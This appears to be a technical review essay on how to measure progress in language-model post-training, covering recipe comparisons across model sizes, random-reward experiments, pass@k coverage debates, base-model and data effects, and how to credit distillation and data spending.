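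The ranking of post-training methods can change with the size of the model. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) used about 240 training runs to compare methods on Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. The methods included DPO and its variant SimPO, which learn from pairs of better and worse answers. At 1.5 billion parameters, SimPO scored 38.7% on the GSM8K mathematics test, far below DPO's 49.1% and ordinary fine-tuning's 54.4%. At 7 billion, SimPO came first with 85.8%, and ordinary fine-tuning came last with 76.4%.

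Part of this reversal comes from the scoring, because Li's main scores require a strict answer format. At 7 billion parameters, extracting answers more flexibly lowers SimPO's score by 4.9 points and raises that of ordinary fine-tuning by 3.9, which leaves a gap of less than 1 point. Li also could not run a form of GRPO, the best method at 1.5 billion parameters, on the larger model. The results are a good reason not to extrapolate from a small experiment, but they are weak evidence that SimPO is the better method for large models.

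Li also trained 20 variants of DPO five times each, and none was significantly better than the original. The best scored 4.1 points higher, but this did not meet the stricter significance threshold needed when testing so many variants. Some may give modest gains, but counting new methods would still greatly exaggerate progress in this family.

Small experiments can also miss improvements that matter only at scale. A method that keeps a thousand-chip run stable for months may show no advantage in a run that lasts a day. In a milder case, Khatri and colleagues' rerun of DeepSeek's recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, so an experiment limited to 4,000 would have missed the problem.

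### Rerunning each year's recipe on one base model

None of these studies gives a yearly rate, but the same design could. Researchers would apply the best known recipe from each year to a separate copy of one base model. They would count the compute each run used for rollouts, updates and graders, and test every finished model on the same questions with the same limit on output tokens. The questions would have to be newer than the data used to train the base model and the data used in any of the recipes.

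Suppose the 2024 recipe needs 16,000 GPU-hours to reach a score of 60%, the 2025 recipe 6,400 and the 2026 recipe 3,200. The gains are 2.5x in the first year and 2x in the second, for an average of about 2.2x a year. The researchers would repeat the calculation at several scores, because the recipes' curves of score against compute may cross. If only the 2026 recipe can reach 65%, there is no finite rate at that score, and they would have to report the higher ceiling separately.

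Khatri and colleagues came closest to this experiment. They reran DeepSeek's GRPO recipe, a GRPO variant called DAPO, and the recipes behind Mistral's Magistral and MiniMax-M1 on their 8-billion-parameter model, and their own recipe, ScaleRL, reached a higher ceiling than any of them. But these recipes were all published within about half a year, which is too short to estimate an annual rate. The researchers also replaced each recipe's training data with their own and had to change how DAPO filled its batches. ScaleRL also had an advantage over the older recipes because they designed it on the same model and problems.

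A better version would give every recipe the same tuning budget, run it with both its original settings and new ones, and repeat every run with several seeds. Running five recipes three times each, at 16,000 GPU-hours per run, would take 240,000 GPU-hours before tuning, which is less than Khatri and colleagues used in total. The experiment would also need at least two base models, because a recipe's advantage on one can disappear or reverse on another.

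## Experiments that change the base model

Companies usually change both the post-training recipe and the base model between releases, so comparing two products doesn't show how much the recipe improved. To separate the two effects, some researchers have applied the same training to different base models, or changed what a base model had learned before that training.

### Gains from random rewards

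In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using several kinds of reward, some unrelated to whether an answer was right. The table gives the gains they reported on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
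| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (rewards assigned at random) | 21.4 |
| The required format | 13.8 |

The results with random rewards suggest that information about which answers were correct added only about 7.7 of the 29.1 points the model gained in the first experiment. Someone who ran only that experiment would attribute the whole gain to mathematics the recipe had taught the model. The same random rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

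Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which under random rewards tends to make a model's likely behaviors even more likely. One such behavior in Qwen2.5-Math is reasoning by writing code without running it. Spurious rewards raised the share of its answers with code from 65% to over 90%. This change raises a model's score only if the model is more accurate when it reasons in code.

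Memorised test questions make these results harder to interpret. Qwen2.5's pretraining data probably included much of MATH-500, so the strengthened behaviour could be recall, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, notes that the gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model. It treats the cause as an open question because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

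Some of the gain may not need training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same researchers report that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by about 19 points over the default prompt. In the contamination experiments, dropping the official chat format had raised the score by nearly the same amount as random rewards did here. *Spurious Rewards* is also one of the papers whose starting scores Chandak and colleagues questioned.

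The split between model families is less clear than it first seemed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on prompts with an instruction to solve a maths problem followed by random tokens. The model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The training contained no mathematics to learn from, so the model must already have had the ability to solve the problems or have memorised them. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

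The choice of prompts matters too. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) found that random rewards greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B when it trained on 100 maths problems, but didn't help when it trained on 10,000 varied prompts. When a fine-tuned version of OLMo 3 went through the same procedure with 100 maths problems, its score on the GSM8K maths test fell from 86% to about 32%, though it kept most of its other abilities.

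### What a base model can do with many attempts

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities, a base model should match its trained version when it gets enough attempts. Pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, can be used to test this. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on each attempt. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance on eight and no chance on the other two.

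| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 72% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 100 | 99% | 80% |

The trained model is far more useful to anyone who wants one good answer. But it no longer solves two problems that the base model occasionally solved, and the base model scores higher when both are given 32 or more attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of crossing in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per question. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained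 model's solutions, although this check covered only two AIME problems.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model sample its existing solutions more efficiently without giving it new ones. By contrast, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher at every number of attempts after training on worked answers from R1, a stronger model.

They also measured how far six reinforcement learning algorithms fell short of the base model's potential, by subtracting each trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. The gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six, so on this measure the choice of algorithm made very little difference compared with what the base model could already reach.

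### Lucky guesses

A model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. Another language model checked the reasoning in each solution several times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts. The advantage was less apparent on MATH-500 and absent on Minerva.

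Lucky guesses cannot explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They saw the same crossing in programming, where a program has to pass a set of tests and guessing rarely works. They also read solutions to the problems that the models solved least often. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. But GSM8K problems are much easier than AIME problems, and Yue and colleagues could check only about six AIME problems per model. The objection about lucky guesses is therefore strongest for hard contests with short numerical answers, which many reinforcement learning papers use as their main test.

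### Longer training and harder tasks

Another reply is that the training runs were too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, periodically resetting the reference model. They reported that it solved some tasks that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. But performance stagnated or declined after thousands of steps, according to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*.

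*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four researchers with ProRL, later compared such models with their starting models on each question, with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance explains some of these differences, since a model with a one in 1,000 chance of solving a question will fail all of 1,000 attempts about 37% of the time. But chance alone would not produce nearly four times as many losses as gains.

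The same comparison shows how much a user could gain from training that adds no coverage. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both the ProRL model and its starting model solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, training raised first-attempt accuracy from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% of problems and the trained model solved 30%.

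New abilities appear more clearly on tasks unlike anything in pretraining. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a programming language based on a puzzle game about sorting robots. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test problems in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Training with pass-or-fail rewards failed because there were no successes to reinforce. The researchers then tried giving partial credit for each test a program passed, and switched to pass-or-fail rewards once the model occasionally succeeded. For about 450 more steps, the model solved under 1% of problems. Its success rate then rose sharply, and by the end of training it solved the whole family.

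This is strong evidence against the view that reinforcement learning can only select among solutions the base model already produces. The trained models in the study did well on harder versions and new combinations of familiar problems, but poorly on problems that needed a different kind of solution. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found similar transfer on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to handle more numbers and unfamiliar arrangements of the calculation, though some arrangements remained difficult.

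*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* offers a way to reconcile these findings. The researchers pretrained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial arithmetic stories, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 calculation steps. Reinforcement learning on these problems made the models more reliable at solving them but never raised pass@128. When the researchers instead used problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the base model could sometimes solve, pass@128 on longer problems rose by up to 42 points. Yue and colleagues tested mostly familiar kinds of mathematics and code, where these results suggest that reinforcement learning would add little coverage.

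### Changing what the base model already knows

Much of what looks like newly learned reasoning is present before reinforcement learning starts. Yue and colleagues cite several studies which found that habits such as checking and revising an answer already appear in the base model. They also found long, reflective and correct solutions among 2,048 attempts by a base model at the hardest 2024 AIME problems. If a newer base model shows these habits more often, perhaps because its pretraining data contains more worked reasoning, the same post-training recipe has more to reinforce.

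Clay and colleagues tested the effect of prior knowledge directly. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards the correct solution to a problem from the 2025 AIME, and another copy away from it. They then applied the same reinforcement learning to both copies and the original model. The table shows how often each model solved the problem.

| Starting model | Before training | After pass-or-fail rewards | After partial credit |
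|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned towards the solution | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unaltered | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Fine-tuned away from the solution | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With pass-or-fail rewards, the same recipe added 59 points to one model and 6 to another. Partial credit almost removed the difference between them, so a better recipe can sometimes make up for a weaker base model. But the researchers knew the solution in advance and could reward five specific steps towards it. Writing such rewards for thousands of problems would be much harder, and training on one problem does not show that a model has become better at mathematics.

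The arithmetic experiments found a similar threshold for unfamiliar settings. The researchers varied how often pretraining included very simple problems set in a second kind of story. When these problems made up none or only 0.1% of the data, later reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skills to that setting. At 1%, the skills transferred even to problems with 20 steps. A change to 1% of a company's pretraining data could therefore determine whether its recipe succeeds, and an outsider would be unlikely to notice the change.

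*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reached a related conclusion with existing models from the Qwen and Llama families. The models learned to combine skills through reinforcement learning only after they had learned the separate skills through fine-tuning.

Developers can supply what is missing with mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from a narrower set of data that resembles the reinforcement learning tasks. In the arithmetic experiments, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems, with the same total compute. Someone who looked only at the reinforcement learning stage would see a shorter run with a better result and conclude that the algorithm had become more efficient.

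### The base-model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, training can depend strongly on the base model. Each response has N tokens, with k options for each token. The grader returns 1 for the single correct response and 0 for every other. A random guess is correct with probability 1/k^N, which is one in 10²⁰ for 10 options and 20 tokens.

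Each time the grader checks a response counts as one reward query. To bring the average error down to ε, the best methods need roughly

reward queries ≈ (1/Q(ε) + 1/ε) / γ²,

leaving out logarithmic factors. The term γ measures how clearly the correct tokens can be separated from the wrong ones. Q(ε) describes the base model's weak spot. To find Q(5%), for example, a researcher would rank all questions by the base model's chance of giving the correct response, and read off that chance at the edge of the worst 5%. If it is one in 1,000, then 1/Q is 1,000. If the base model is no better than guessing there, 1/Q is k^N, which grows exponentially with the length of the response.

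The proof relies on the assumptions that only the model's last layer is trained and that some setting of that layer scores every correct token at least γ higher than its rivals. The exponential scaling is also a worst case. On some problems, no algorithm can avoid it with these rewards, but other problems may be easier.

Real reinforcement learning changes the whole network, and most problems have many acceptable solutions. Practice on one problem can also help with another. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a model learned a task it had never solved after the researchers mixed easier versions into its training. The theorem therefore does not limit what companies can achieve, though it does explain why pass-or-fail training stalled in Sun's and Clay's experiments.

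The theory also explains why partial credit works. If a grader can check each token as the model writes it, the model can search for one token at a time. The worst-case search then grows with N × k, which is 200 in the example, instead of 10²⁰. Graders that reliable are rare outside artificial tasks.

A small test on real models fits the theory. On MATH-500, the post-trained Qwen3-8B answered correctly more often than its base model across most of the difficulty range, but on the hardest questions the estimated chance of a correct answer was zero for both.

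### Comparing old and new recipes on old and new base models

These results mean that a better base model can make an unchanged recipe look improved. Suppose last year's base model solved a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts, and this year's solves it once in 100. The same recipe now needs about a hundredth as many rollouts to produce a first success. An outsider who compared the two reinforcement learning runs might conclude that the recipe had improved by up to 100x, even though the whole improvement came from earlier training.

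A fair comparison needs four training runs, with each recipe applied to each base model. The scores below are hypothetical.

| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 40% | 46% |
| New base model | 58% | 70% |

Comparing only the two released models shows a rise from 40% to 70%. The old recipe on the new base model already reaches 58%, so 18 of the 30 points require no change in the recipe. Compared with the old recipe, the new recipe adds 6 points on the old base model and 12 on the new one. Both figures are correct, and averaging them would hide that the new recipe helps more on the stronger base model.

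In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a design of this kind to study how models balance honesty with kindness. They did eight runs, one for each combination of two starting models, two sets of human or artificial feedback and two training algorithms. The starting model and its pretraining data seemed to matter more than the feedback or the algorithm. This result concerns manners rather than reasoning, but the same design would work for mathematics or programming.

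Adding a run with random rewards on each base model to the comparison would show how much of the gain doesn't depend on information about correct answers. Testing every model with both one attempt and several hundred attempts per task would help distinguish more reliable success on tasks the model could already solve from the ability to solve new ones, provided the answers are hard to guess.

The researchers would also have to decide whether mid-training counts as part of the base model or part of the recipe. If a company mid-trains its new base model on data that resembles its reinforcement learning tasks, the recipe's gain will look larger when that stage is counted as part of the recipe. Outsiders usually cannot run either version of the experiment, because companies rarely release the base models of their leading products. The companies could, if they have kept their old base models and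 the code and data for their old recipes.

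## Separating better data from better algorithms

Applying an old and a new recipe to the same base model shows how much the recipe improved, but not which part improved. Every recipe combines data, which the model trains on, with an algorithm, which determines how the data changes the model's parameters. A company can buy better problems without changing its algorithm, or find a better way to learn from the problems it already has. Either change can lower the compute needed to reach a given score, so a compute-equivalent gain doesn't distinguish between them.

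### Where the line blurs

One practical test is to count an improvement as data if a developer could send it to another company as a file for use with an unchanged training program. By this test, a list of mathematics problems is data and a new loss function is an algorithmic improvement, but much of post-training falls in between.

| Part of the recipe | Reason to call it data | Reason to call it algorithm |
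|---|---|---|
| Problem sets | People write or collect them | A program may choose which problems to use as training goes on |
| Reinforcement learning environments | Each one adds a task | Their software determines what the model can see and do |
| Graders | They come with the task, like an answer key | They calculate the reward behind every update |
| Filtered examples | The result is a smaller set of examples | A program or another model does the filtering |
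| Reasoning traces from a stronger model | The student learns from them as ordinary text | The stronger model's own training made them possible |

For example, partial credit let Qwen3-4B-Instruct learn a programming language in which it had never solved a problem. The researchers changed the grader, but not the problems or the rule for updating the model.

Epoch AI's essay on algorithmic progress counts better data as part of it, because the essay is about how much compute a given level of capability requires. Its author prefers the term "software progress" for this reason. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that forecasters should track compute, algorithms and data separately. He points out that Qwen3 is far better than Llama 2 despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup, and he attributes the difference mostly to data that is closer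 to the tasks people measure. He bases this on his impression from working in the field and offers no measurements.

A broad definition of algorithmic progress, which includes better data, is enough for predicting how much compute a follower will need. Separating data from algorithms matters more for predicting what a company could do with a fixed stock of chips, because better data may require thousands of hours of expert work, while a better loss function requires only an idea and some experiments.

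How researchers measure the outcome also affects how much data progress their estimates include. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, better training data only slightly lowers loss on a fixed text but can greatly raise benchmark scores. This could be one reason estimates based on benchmarks, such as the 16x to 60x a year for catch-up progress, are so much higher than the 3x a year based on loss.

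### A two-by-two example

Suppose a company trains the same base model four times with the same compute, using each combination of old and new data and algorithm.

| | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 40 | 45 |
| New data | 55 | 70 |

The score rises by 30 points in total. If the company introduces the new algorithm first, the algorithm adds 5 points and the data then adds 25. If it introduces the data first, the data adds 15 points and the algorithm 15. The algorithm therefore deserves between 17% and 50% of the credit, depending only on the order. The two improvements help each other, and the size of this effect is

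70 − 55 − 45 + 40 = 10 points.

A common solution is to average each one's contribution over all possible orders, which gives the Shapley value, a concept from game theory. In this example, the algorithm gets 10 points and the data gets 20. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* used Shapley values to divide progress in image recognition among algorithms, compute and data.

The averages always add up to the total gain, but they don't predict the result of any particular decision. A company that already has the new data would gain 15 points from the new algorithm, not 10. If reinforcement learning and checkable problems were each useless without the other, the score might be 40 with neither, 40 with either one alone, and 70 with both. Each would get credit for 15 points, although neither adds anything alone.

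### Experiments that change only the data

Researchers can avoid this problem by holding the algorithm fixed. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had a Gemini reasoning model write a reasoning trace and answer for each. They selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well formatted, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on other subsets of the collection.

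| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 selected examples | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 chosen only for variety | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

Training took 394 GPU-hours on the full set and 7 on the selected examples. If the two results are equally good, careful selection gives a compute-equivalent gain of about 56x without any change to the algorithm. But the AIME has only 30 questions, so the 95% interval for the full set's advantage is wide, from −13 to +20 points.

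One training setting mattered as much as the data selection. When Muennighoff and colleagues limited training examples to 4,096 tokens, which cut off 74% of them, the AIME score was 30.0%. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, no examples were cut off and the score was 50.0%. The limit is part of the training program, but it affects the score by changing the text the model trains on, so the 20-point difference is hard to attribute to either data or algorithms.

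In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model separately on three datasets. Its average score on ten benchmarks started at 49.9% and rose to 72.8% after training on 817 examples, but only to 58.3% after training on a public set of 114,000. Training on 100,000 examples with shorter solutions lowered it to 32.3%, so more data can make a model worse.

They also varied the training examples in two smaller experiments. In the first, training on the best-written solutions to a set of 500 problems gave an AIME score about 15 points higher than training on the worst-written solutions to the same problems. In the second, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions, and replacing 500 easy problems with 500 from past AIME contests raised the score by 16 points, to 51.5%. The second gain combines the effect of harder problems with the effect of practicing for the test. Better examples also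 taught the models to write longer answers, so some of the improvement comes from using more compute at inference.

The size of the overall gain is uncertain too. Ye and colleagues report that their starting model scored 16.5% on the 2024 AIME, while Muennighoff and colleagues report 26.7% for the same model. The LIMO model scored 57.1%, so the gain is about 41 or 30 points, depending on which baseline is used.

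Such small sets work only if the model has already learned most of what it needs. When Ye and colleagues trained the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on their 817 examples, it reached only 10.0% on the AIME. They attribute Qwen2.5's higher score to better pretraining data, though part of the gap could also come from Qwen2.5 recalling leaked test questions.

The largest of these studies, *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), ran more than 1,000 experiments. Each changed one step in building a set of 31,600 examples, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the result. The choice of questions mattered most. The best and worst sources of programming questions led to average scores 17.2 points apart, and drawing on the best two sources gave scores about 5 points higher than mixing 16. Removing answers that looked wrong gave no significant benefit. This fits the s1 results, where a grader judged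 only 53.6% of the selected solutions correct.

The project's successive models show how much data alone can add.

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 12.7% | 31.8% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 25.3% | 44.1% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 38.7% | 47.0% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 53.3% | 53.7% |

The first two steps improve the data but also use much more of it, and so more compute. The last step is more informative, because the AIME score rose by 14.6 points while the number of examples grew by only 20%. Guha and colleagues also kept the 2025 AIME out of their experiments until they had settled on a method. This 7-billion-parameter model scored higher when trained on their data than on either the LIMO examples or an updated s1 set, so a thousand examples may be enough for a larger model but not a smaller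 one.

All these results come from fine-tuning on examples. In reinforcement learning, *LIMR* (2025) found that 1,389 automatically selected problems worked at least as well as the full set of 8,523. That saving came from the choice of problems, since the reinforcement learning algorithm had not changed.

Open pipelines let researchers follow a model through every stage of post-training. *Tulu 3* (2024) came with its data and full recipe, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes successive stages of fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. In the main reasoning series, the base model goes through fine-tuning, then preference tuning with about 200,000 pairs of answers, then reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts.

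Each of these stages introduces both new data and a new way of learning from it, so comparing a model before and after a stage does not separate their effects. Four other versions come closer by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, each with a different kind of task, such as mathematics or programming. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) instead varies the architecture, putting a different model through fine-tuning and preference tuning on nearly the same data as Olmo 3. The open pipelines still lack a run that combines last year's data with this year's algorithm.

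### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Distillation is the hardest case because training a student model can take very little compute even when training the model that wrote its data took a great deal. Epoch AI notes that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, a 2018 Google language model, after training with 3% of BERT's compute. DistilBERT's efficiency depends on how much of BERT's own training the researcher includes. The table does not account for the 3% of capability that DistilBERT lost.

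| Treatment of BERT's training | Compute charged to DistilBERT | Gain over BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 3% of BERT's | 33x |
| Divide it among 100 students | 4% | 25x |
| Divide it among 10 students | 13% | 7.7x |
| Charge all of it to DistilBERT | 103% | 0.97x |

The same model is therefore 33 times as efficient as its teacher if the teacher's compute is left out, and slightly less efficient if it is included. Leaving it out suits a forecast of catch-up progress. A company that trained a large model only to produce data for a smaller one should count all of the large model's compute. Dividing the compute among the teacher's uses seems fair when it has many students and paying customers, but a student's measured efficiency would then rise whenever somebody trained another student from the same teacher, even though the first student had not changed.

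Measurements of progress at the frontier should usually count all the compute used to produce a model, including the compute used to train any model it was distilled from. Epoch AI points out that a company whose largest run used 10²⁵ FLOP can't use distillation to reach a higher level of capability with another run of that size.

A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the Gemini reasoning traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1, keeping the same 1,000 questions and training procedure. The score on the 2025 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or seven more correct answers out of 30. Gains on three other tests were smaller, between 2 and 7 points. The improvement came from changing the teacher model, whose reinforcement learning DeepSeek had paid for, but it would usually be counted as a large algorithmic gain in one week at almost constant compute.

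It is also hard to predict how useful a teacher model's data will be from the teacher's own scores. In the OpenThoughts experiments, students trained on traces from Alibaba's QwQ-32B outscored students trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1 by about 2 points when the traces covered programming and 3 when they covered mathematics. Yet R1 itself scored 8 points higher than QwQ-32B on GPQA Diamond and 23 points higher on a set of Indian entrance exam questions. Adding a fixed share of the teacher's compute to the student's total would therefore not reflect how much the student had learned from the teacher.

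Even excluding the teacher's training, generating data can take more compute than training on it. The traces for the s1 collection averaged 3,600 tokens and totaled about 212 million. If the Gemini model had as many active parameters as the student, generating the traces would have taken about three times as much compute as fine-tuning on the 1,000 selected examples, or about 21 GPU-hours. Adding this to the fine-tuning runs on both the selected examples and the full collection would lower selection's gain from 56x to about 15x (415/28). Selection also used compute, because two Qwen models attempted each of the roughly 50,000 questions left after the first checks.

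Companies now distil their own models as a standard part of post-training. Lambert describes the typical recipe of 2026, in which a developer trains a single student to match several specialist teachers, much as DeepSeek did for V3.2. DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models were trained this way. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5, in which case some of o3's large gain over GPT-4o would come from GPT-4.5's pretraining.

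### Spending on environments and experts

Some inputs to better data don't appear in compute figures. Millidge put the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, at around $1 billion each in 2025, and believed that most of it came from large AI developers. The developers pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers. They also buy reinforcement learning environments, including near-exact copies of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments.

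Suppose a company's old recipe used $1 million of compute and $100,000 of data. Its new recipe uses the same compute and $3 million of data. To match the new result, the old recipe would have needed $4 million of compute. The compute-equivalent gain is 4x, but the total cost of reaching the new score has barely fallen, from $4.1 million to $4 million. If the company reuses the new data in five training runs, the cost per run falls to $1.6 million, a 2.6x saving over the old recipe. As with teachers, the saving depends on how many models share the cost of the data.

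This spending also affects how long fast progress can last. Millidge thought it plausible, though he had little evidence for the rate, that spending on data was growing 3–4x a year, about as fast as spending on compute but from a much lower base. If he is right, some of the measured improvement in recipes comes from a budget that cannot grow this fast forever. AI models could lower the cost by building environments, and the gains would then depend less on human labour.

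New environments can also change how much compute training uses. Lambert shows figures from one day of reinforcement learning at Microsoft AI, where the median attempt took 7 minutes for a mathematics or science problem and 93 minutes for a software engineering task. Replacing one kind of problem with the other could therefore change the compute per attempt considerably, so fixing the number of attempts in an experiment doesn't necessarily control for compute.

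### Byrnes's argument and the replies

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that much of what people call exponential algorithmic progress is better data and one-off optimisation. He thinks that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have made training less than 10 times as efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. Adapting software to particular chips can also make training much more efficient, but only until the chips reach their peak speed.

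Byrnes mainly questions a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic progress was about 4x a year. Over seven years, that would be about 16,000x. Byrnes suspects that some of this progress is counted twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their peak speed, fall to 40% when it builds a larger cluster, and return to 60% after months of engineering. The company might record a 1.5x algorithmic gain, but the chips are only as efficient as they were before, and the compute figures already include the larger cluster.

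As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, roughly 600 times less than the $43,000 or so it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests that cheaper hardware contributed 6x, better learning algorithms 5x, optimisation 2.5x and better data 8x. These numbers multiply to 600, but he chose them to be plausible and did not measure them. He notes that he has never trained a language model.

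Some commenters on the post objected that Amodei had described only the current rate, so multiplying it over seven years was unfair. Another commenter listed many innovations that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including the Muon optimiser, which the commenter put at about 2x by itself. The same commenter noted that the share of peak speed that large training runs achieve had changed by less than 2x since 2019, which supports Byrnes's view that optimisation mostly keeps pace with larger clusters. After the discussion, Byrnes raised the estimate for learning algorithms from 3–5x to 10x.

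Byrnes puts reinforcement learning in a separate category of changes that are hard to express as efficiency. A commenter replied that they can be expressed this way, because a small model trained with reinforcement learning can match a larger one trained without it. The commenter would also count synthetic data as algorithmic progress, since better algorithms produce it. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, is a clear example. The reply is convincing on this point, and it leaves Byrnes's case much stronger for pretraining than for post-training.

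The two sides also disagreed about distillation. The commenter saw it as a one-time gain, because small distilled models stay about the same distance behind the large models that teach them. Byrnes replied that a better teacher produces a better student of the same size, so the compute needed to reach a fixed score keeps falling as teachers improve. The commenter accepted this for students of a fixed size. The continuing gain therefore comes from better teachers, which is another reason to include their compute.

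Millidge had proposed settling the larger question by training old and new recipes on old and new data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, reports such an experiment for pretraining. The experiment paired each of seven public model recipes, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, with each of seven public text collections from the same years. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12.0x gain on a set of fairly easy benchmarks, and better recipes gave a 3.7x gain. These figures are close to Byrnes's guesses of 8x and 5x.

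The order problem also appears in this experiment. The article treats the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But independent compute gains would multiply to 44x, and the combined improvement was only 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 versions, the new recipes are worth 3.7x on the old data but only about 1.25x on the new data. Data and algorithms partly substitute for each other here, whereas they reinforced each other in the two-by-two example.

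These ratios may not hold at the frontier. The runs were tiny, and the article suggests that filtering helps small models more than large ones, while many model improvements matter mainly because they make very large runs possible. A post-training version of the experiment would need a common base model, several years of environments and reasoning traces, and the algorithms that companies used with them. It would also need a rule for counting the teacher models' compute, since the newest traces would probably come from the most compute-intensive models.
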